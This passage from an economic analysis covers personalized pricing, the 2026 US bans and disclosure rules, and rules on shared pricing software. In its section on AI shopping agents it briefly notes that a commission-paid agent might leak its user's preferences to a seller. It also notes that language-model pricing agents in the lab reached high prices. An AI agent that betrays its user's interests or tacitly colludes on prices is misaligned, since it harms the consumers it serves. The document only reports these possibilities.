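When a shop posts one price, one person's search can help another, as when a friend finds the same headphones for less across town. Under personalized pricing, the friend's price may not be available to you, and a comparison site can't list a price that the seller sets only after you identify yourself. In Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), the retail analyst Neil Saunders says that shoppers see the prices in their own browser but not in anyone else's. Many therefore don't know that a price is personal.

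Comparing prices also takes more work. To find out what a rival would charge them, customers have to give the rival their data, perhaps by opening an account or filling in a form. The second-best rule assumes that comparing takes no effort. Customers who don't compare are in effect captive.

### AI shopping agents

An AI shopping agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that searches for products on a customer's behalf and may also bargain and pay. It could request a personal price from ten sellers in the time a person takes to request one.

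Suppose agents turn half of the captives into people who compare in the market where each of two sellers holds a quarter of the customers captive. If sellers charge everyone the same price, the average surplus of the remaining captives rises from 1.38 to 1.65, because the sellers compete harder. But if sellers can tell who is captive, competition for the people who compare no longer lowers the price captives pay. The remaining captives still pay the monopoly price and keep 0.50. Only the people who use agents gain, and their surplus rises from 0.50 to 2.

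Agents could even help sellers sort their customers. A request from an agent shows that the buyer is comparing offers, so a seller may infer that a buyer who visits without one is captive. When sellers are evenly matched, identifying captive buyers this way lowers total consumer surplus.

Experiments suggest that agents aren't yet dependable buyers. Researchers at Microsoft built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which language models act for both customers and businesses. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the most efficient outcome. They did much worse as the number of options grew, and all of them tended to accept the first proposal they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. An agent that accepts the first offer never collects the second-best offer, which would keep the price down.

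In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), language models bargained with each other over consumer goods. Results differed widely between models, and some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable deals. A shopper with a cheap agent may therefore do badly against a seller with an expensive one. Models have improved a lot since these tests, so the errors may be smaller now, but one side's agent could still be better than the other's.

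An agent could also carry out the strategy on the street. It would tell its user's favorite seller nothing and prove the user's preferences to all the others. Ali and colleagues expected something like this from intermediaries that can certify that a person's income or age falls within a range. This would work only if the agent served the buyer. An agent owned by a marketplace or paid by commission might have reasons to tell the favorite too.

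### Bans on personalized pricing

American lawmakers have mostly chosen to ban personalized pricing, which they call surveillance pricing. WSGR Data Advisor's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026) describes laws in Connecticut and in Maryland, where the law covers food retailers and delivery services. On July 23, 2026, New Jersey's governor signed a ban that ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) calls one of the strongest in the country. Seattle followed in October, according to Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026).

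The New York City Council passed its ban on November 12 by 44 votes to 5, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. As of December 4, the bill tracker intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) still listed it as awaiting the mayor's signature. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has praised the bill, and under the city's charter a bill becomes law if the mayor neither signs nor vetoes it within 30 days.

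New York State's legislature passed its own ban, the One Fair Price Act, in June. Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31 to act on it and hadn't signed it by mid-November. Smalley reports that supporters fear she will sign it but weaken its wording. California's Assembly had passed a ban by mid-June, according to ArentFox Schiff's *One Price Fits All*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, backed that bill in *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (Schwartz 2026). Smalley's November list of states with a ban didn't include California.

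If a ban works perfectly, it returns a market to uniform pricing. The examples from earlier sections show how differently that can turn out for consumers:

| Market | Consumer surplus, personalized pricing | Consumer surplus, ban |
|---|---|---|
| The street, both sellers have data | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Half of customers captive to A, none to B | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| A quarter captive to each seller | 1.25 | 1.44 |
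| Everyone buys, only A has data, some customers very devoted | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Few people buy, both sellers have data | 0.07 | 0.26 |

A ban hurts buyers in the first two rows, where it ends a price war that was helping them, and helps them in the other three. It would also have helped ZipRecruiter's customers if the alternative had been personal prices with no cap.

CCIA argues that groceries belong in the first row because nearly everyone buys them, several shops compete, and food retailers' net profit averages about 2% of sales. It is right that nearly everyone buys groceries. The 2% figure is weaker evidence because it is profit after rent and wages. A shop that barely breaks even can still charge far more for a carton of eggs than it costs to supply one more. The first row also requires rival shops to have comparable data, and a national chain with a loyalty program has much more than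 a corner shop does.

### What New York's bill would still allow

Real bans have exceptions, which affect the kinds of competition that survive. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), the text of the One Fair Price Act, bars sellers from using personal data to set different prices for the same product. It allows discounts for members of a loyalty program on published terms, and for groups that customers say they belong to, such as veterans or teachers. It also allows discounts based on a customer's past purchases from the same seller, as long as the seller doesn't combine that record with other data. Anyone who meets the published conditions must get the discount.

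The bill would let a seller use its own sales records but not a customer's location or browsing history. In the cinema experiment, each cinema used location data to offer deep discounts to people near its rival, which probably left customers better off. When the cinemas had data on past visits, both charged recent visitors more, which probably left customers worse off. The bill would forbid the location-based discounts, though a cinema could still advertise a discount open to everybody. It would permit something close to the higher prices for recent visitors, because a cinema that gives a discount to everyone except its recent customers has in effect charged those customers more. The experiment covered only two cinemas in one city, but the reasoning is general, because a seller's own records show who already likes it, and poaching a rival's customers requires information about people who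 like the rival.

The value of a discount also depends on the price it starts from. The Business Council of New York State's *The No Discounts for New Yorkers Acts* (2026), written against an earlier version of the bill, accepted that sellers shouldn't use personal data to charge anyone more than the standard price and objected only to losing discounts. But a seller that may only discount can raise the standard price first, as ZipRecruiter could have done by advertising a price of $499. The final text tries to prevent this by requiring that the seller has openly offered the standard price for a substantial recent period, though it doesn't require that many people pay it.

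The bill also exempts insurers, and lenders that price by creditworthiness. The exemption for lenders fits the theory when every lender can identify good borrowers, since a ban would raise those borrowers' repayments from 100 to 125. When only one lender can identify them, the exemption protects the extra profit it earns from that information.

Britain has tried a narrower ban. Since January 2022, its Financial Conduct Authority has required home and car insurers to charge renewing customers no more than an equivalent new customer would pay. The authority forecast savings of £4.2 billion over ten years. People who renew without comparing prices are much like captives, so the rule should help most where insurers have similar numbers of them. If one old insurer had most of them, having to charge a single price would give it less reason to compete for other customers. New customers who used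 to get a cheap first year will generally be worse off.

### Supporters' reasons beyond price

Many supporters of bans object to more than how much people pay, so evidence about consumer surplus would not change their minds. Messineo (2026), in *Senator Rachel May Advances Consumer Protection Bill Targeting Surveillance Pricing*, quotes the state bill's sponsor saying that New Yorkers shouldn't have to wonder whether a price reflects "who they are instead of what they're buying". Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, reports that Council Speaker Julie Menin, the city bill's sponsor, called the practice "insidious and predatory". Even in a price war on the street, two people can pay 0.8 and 0.2 for the same product at the same moment, which can seem unfair to the person who pays 0.8.

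The stronger economic argument for privacy is that consumer surplus, as measured here, leaves out what people lose by being watched. If each customer on the street lost more than 0.5 from being identified, the price war would no longer benefit them. Jin and Vasserman estimate that a typical driver needed an expected gain of $93 to accept monitoring, which suggests that such losses aren't trivial. Samuel Levine, the city's consumer commissioner, says in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) that companies can sell the data they collect for pricing to brokers, who sell it to anyone. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, also told the council that weak privacy law lets brokers exploit people's most sensitive information. The price of a discounted ticket doesn't reflect these losses.

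Levine's other argument is that small businesses can't afford to collect huge amounts of data or build such pricing systems. The models support this part of the supporters' case most directly. When only one seller has data, consumers often do worse than under uniform pricing, and the sellers without data lose as well.

Distrust is harder to weigh because much of the evidence behind it is ambiguous. According to NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing*, a study found that some Instacart shoppers paid up to 23% more than others for the same item in the same store at the same time, and estimated that this could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. But different prices don't prove that a seller used personal data. ZipRecruiter's experiment, for example, set different prices for different people at random. The New York bill's definition would not cover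 a random price test.

Accounts of Target's app disagree about whether prices were higher inside or outside its stores. Smalley reports that Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit that accused it of showing lower prices to people in its parking lots than to people inside. Kim describes a television priced at $499 inside a store and $599 outside it. The second-best rule would predict Smalley's version, since a shopper already in the aisle is less likely to go elsewhere.

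### Disclosure

Since November 10, 2025, New York has required personalized prices to carry the label "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". A seller that omits it faces a fine of up to $1,000 per violation. The state's attorney general has begun to use the law, and Duane Morris' *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is in Effect* (2026) mentions a January letter asking Instacart about reported price differences. The One Fair Price Act would replace the label with a ban.

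The Federal Trade Commission proposed a disclosure policy on August 19, 2026, by a vote of 2 to 0, and took comments until September 18. Sellers would have to say clearly that a price is personalized, what it depends on and what type of data they used, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026). The agency would treat failure to disclose personalized pricing as potentially deceptive, because shoppers expect everyone to see the same price. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that the agency has no power to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances, according to ABC News' *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (2026).

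In October the agency also ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. Spivack had expected the agency's earlier inquiry to lead nowhere, but the new orders may produce an official account of how common personalized pricing is.

Since 2022, the European Union has required online sellers to tell buyers when they have used automated decision-making to personalize a price, though sellers needn't explain how. Britain had left the EU by then and didn't have to adopt the rule.

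New York's label doesn't tell customers whether other people pay more or less. It helps only if they act on it, for example by asking a rival for a price or hiding their data. The FTC's version would be more useful, since customers who know that a price reflects their past purchases can log out before they shop. But logging out gains them little if there is only one seller, as the all-or-nothing case showed.

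Warning customers may also change their behavior in ways that affect competition. When sellers on the street could recognize old customers, they charged more for the first purchase if customers looked ahead. A notice that made everyone look ahead would therefore reduce each buyer's surplus by about a third of a unit, which is most of their gain from recognition.

With a single seller, the result is the opposite. If customers don't look ahead, the seller charges 0.57 for the first purchase and their total surplus is 0.22. If they do, the price falls to 0.30 and their surplus rises to 0.33. So a notice about the use of purchase history protects customers from a monopolist but can weaken a price war between competing sellers.

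Labels and bans do little about which products a seller shows. In one of the FTC's hypothetical examples, a seller infers from data that a shopper is a new parent and shows them more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results. New York's bill wouldn't apply if each thermometer had the same price for everyone. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues in *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026) that the FTC should also limit harmful uses of the data.

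### Making sellers share data

A rule on access to data could give a market two informed sellers instead of one. On the street, a law that made the data broker offer its address list to both shops on equal terms would raise consumer surplus from 2.00 to 2.25, but it would hurt consumers where few people buy. In the open banking models of lending, sharing data helps only if it narrows the gap in prediction. In insurance, sharing weakens the incentive to collect the data.

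Equal access and consumer consent can conflict. Liu and colleagues found that when customers can stay anonymous, a marketplace profits from a pricing tool only if the tool raises its sellers' revenue.

On the street, the tool halves sellers' revenue, so a marketplace that had to respect consent would withdraw it. Prices would return to 1 and consumer surplus would fall from 2.25 to 1.75, not counting any gain in privacy. An equal-access rule would keep both the tool and the price war. A consent rule does better where the tool brings in new buyers, because the marketplace then has a reason to keep offering it.

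Consent also worked well for customers in Ali and colleagues' model, where they could talk to each seller directly. In Liu and colleagues' model, a platform stands between customers and sellers and can decline to offer the tool. Lawmakers who want customers to control their data would therefore do well to let them take it to a rival without the platform's agreement.

### Rules for shared pricing software

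Rules about personal data don't cover software that sets the same high price for everyone. In the United States, the main test of how the law handles such software has involved apartment rents. The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that its software let landlords coordinate rents. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using rival landlords' current private data to recommend rents. RealPage could train its models only on private data at least 12 months old, and a monitor would check that it complied.

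Some states have gone further by restricting shared pricing software. In October 2025 New York banned software that coordinates rents among landlords. A California law in force since January 2026 covers every industry. It forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it forbids pressuring others to adopt the algorithm's prices. An agreement to restrain trade is hard to prove in court. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled against Las Vegas hotel guests, finding that hotels don't restrain trade just by separately licensing the same pricing software.

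Limits on pooled data are the easiest of these rules to defend on economic grounds because they never prevent a price war. Landlords could still forecast demand from their own records, and such forecasting seems to have lowered rents in the recession. But renters would save at most the roughly $25 a month that Calder-Wang and Kim attribute to coordination, and perhaps less if better information accounts for part of it.

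Banning the software itself would have larger effects, both good and bad for renters. In the boom of the late 2010s, landlords without it charged much less than they could have, so renters would have gained more than $25 from a ban. In the recession, these landlords were slow to cut rents, so renters would have lost.

Neither kind of rule covers algorithms that reach high prices separately. The German gas stations may have used different suppliers, and the language models in the laboratory shared no data except the prices each could see. Rules about agreements also don't help when a seller gains just by reacting faster. On the street, one shop's faster reactions lowered consumer surplus from 1.75 to 1.39, although both shops acted alone.

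Limits on the timing of price changes could address how quickly sellers change prices. Introduction 892, a companion to New York City's ban, would stop grocery stores from raising the price of any item more than once in 24 hours. Matching a rival's brief price cut would then be risky, because the shop couldn't raise its price again at will. But the shop's software could still match a cut at once, which makes the rival reluctant to cut. A seller that resets its price once a day could also continue to do so.

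The alternative is to limit the information available to sellers' software. In most tests, language models charged less without access to their rivals' prices. But Germany publishes fuel prices so that drivers can find the cheapest station, and shopping agents need the same kind of information. Lawmakers can't easily give buyers this information without also giving it to sellers' software. Publishing prices with a delay would hinder the software, but drivers need current prices.
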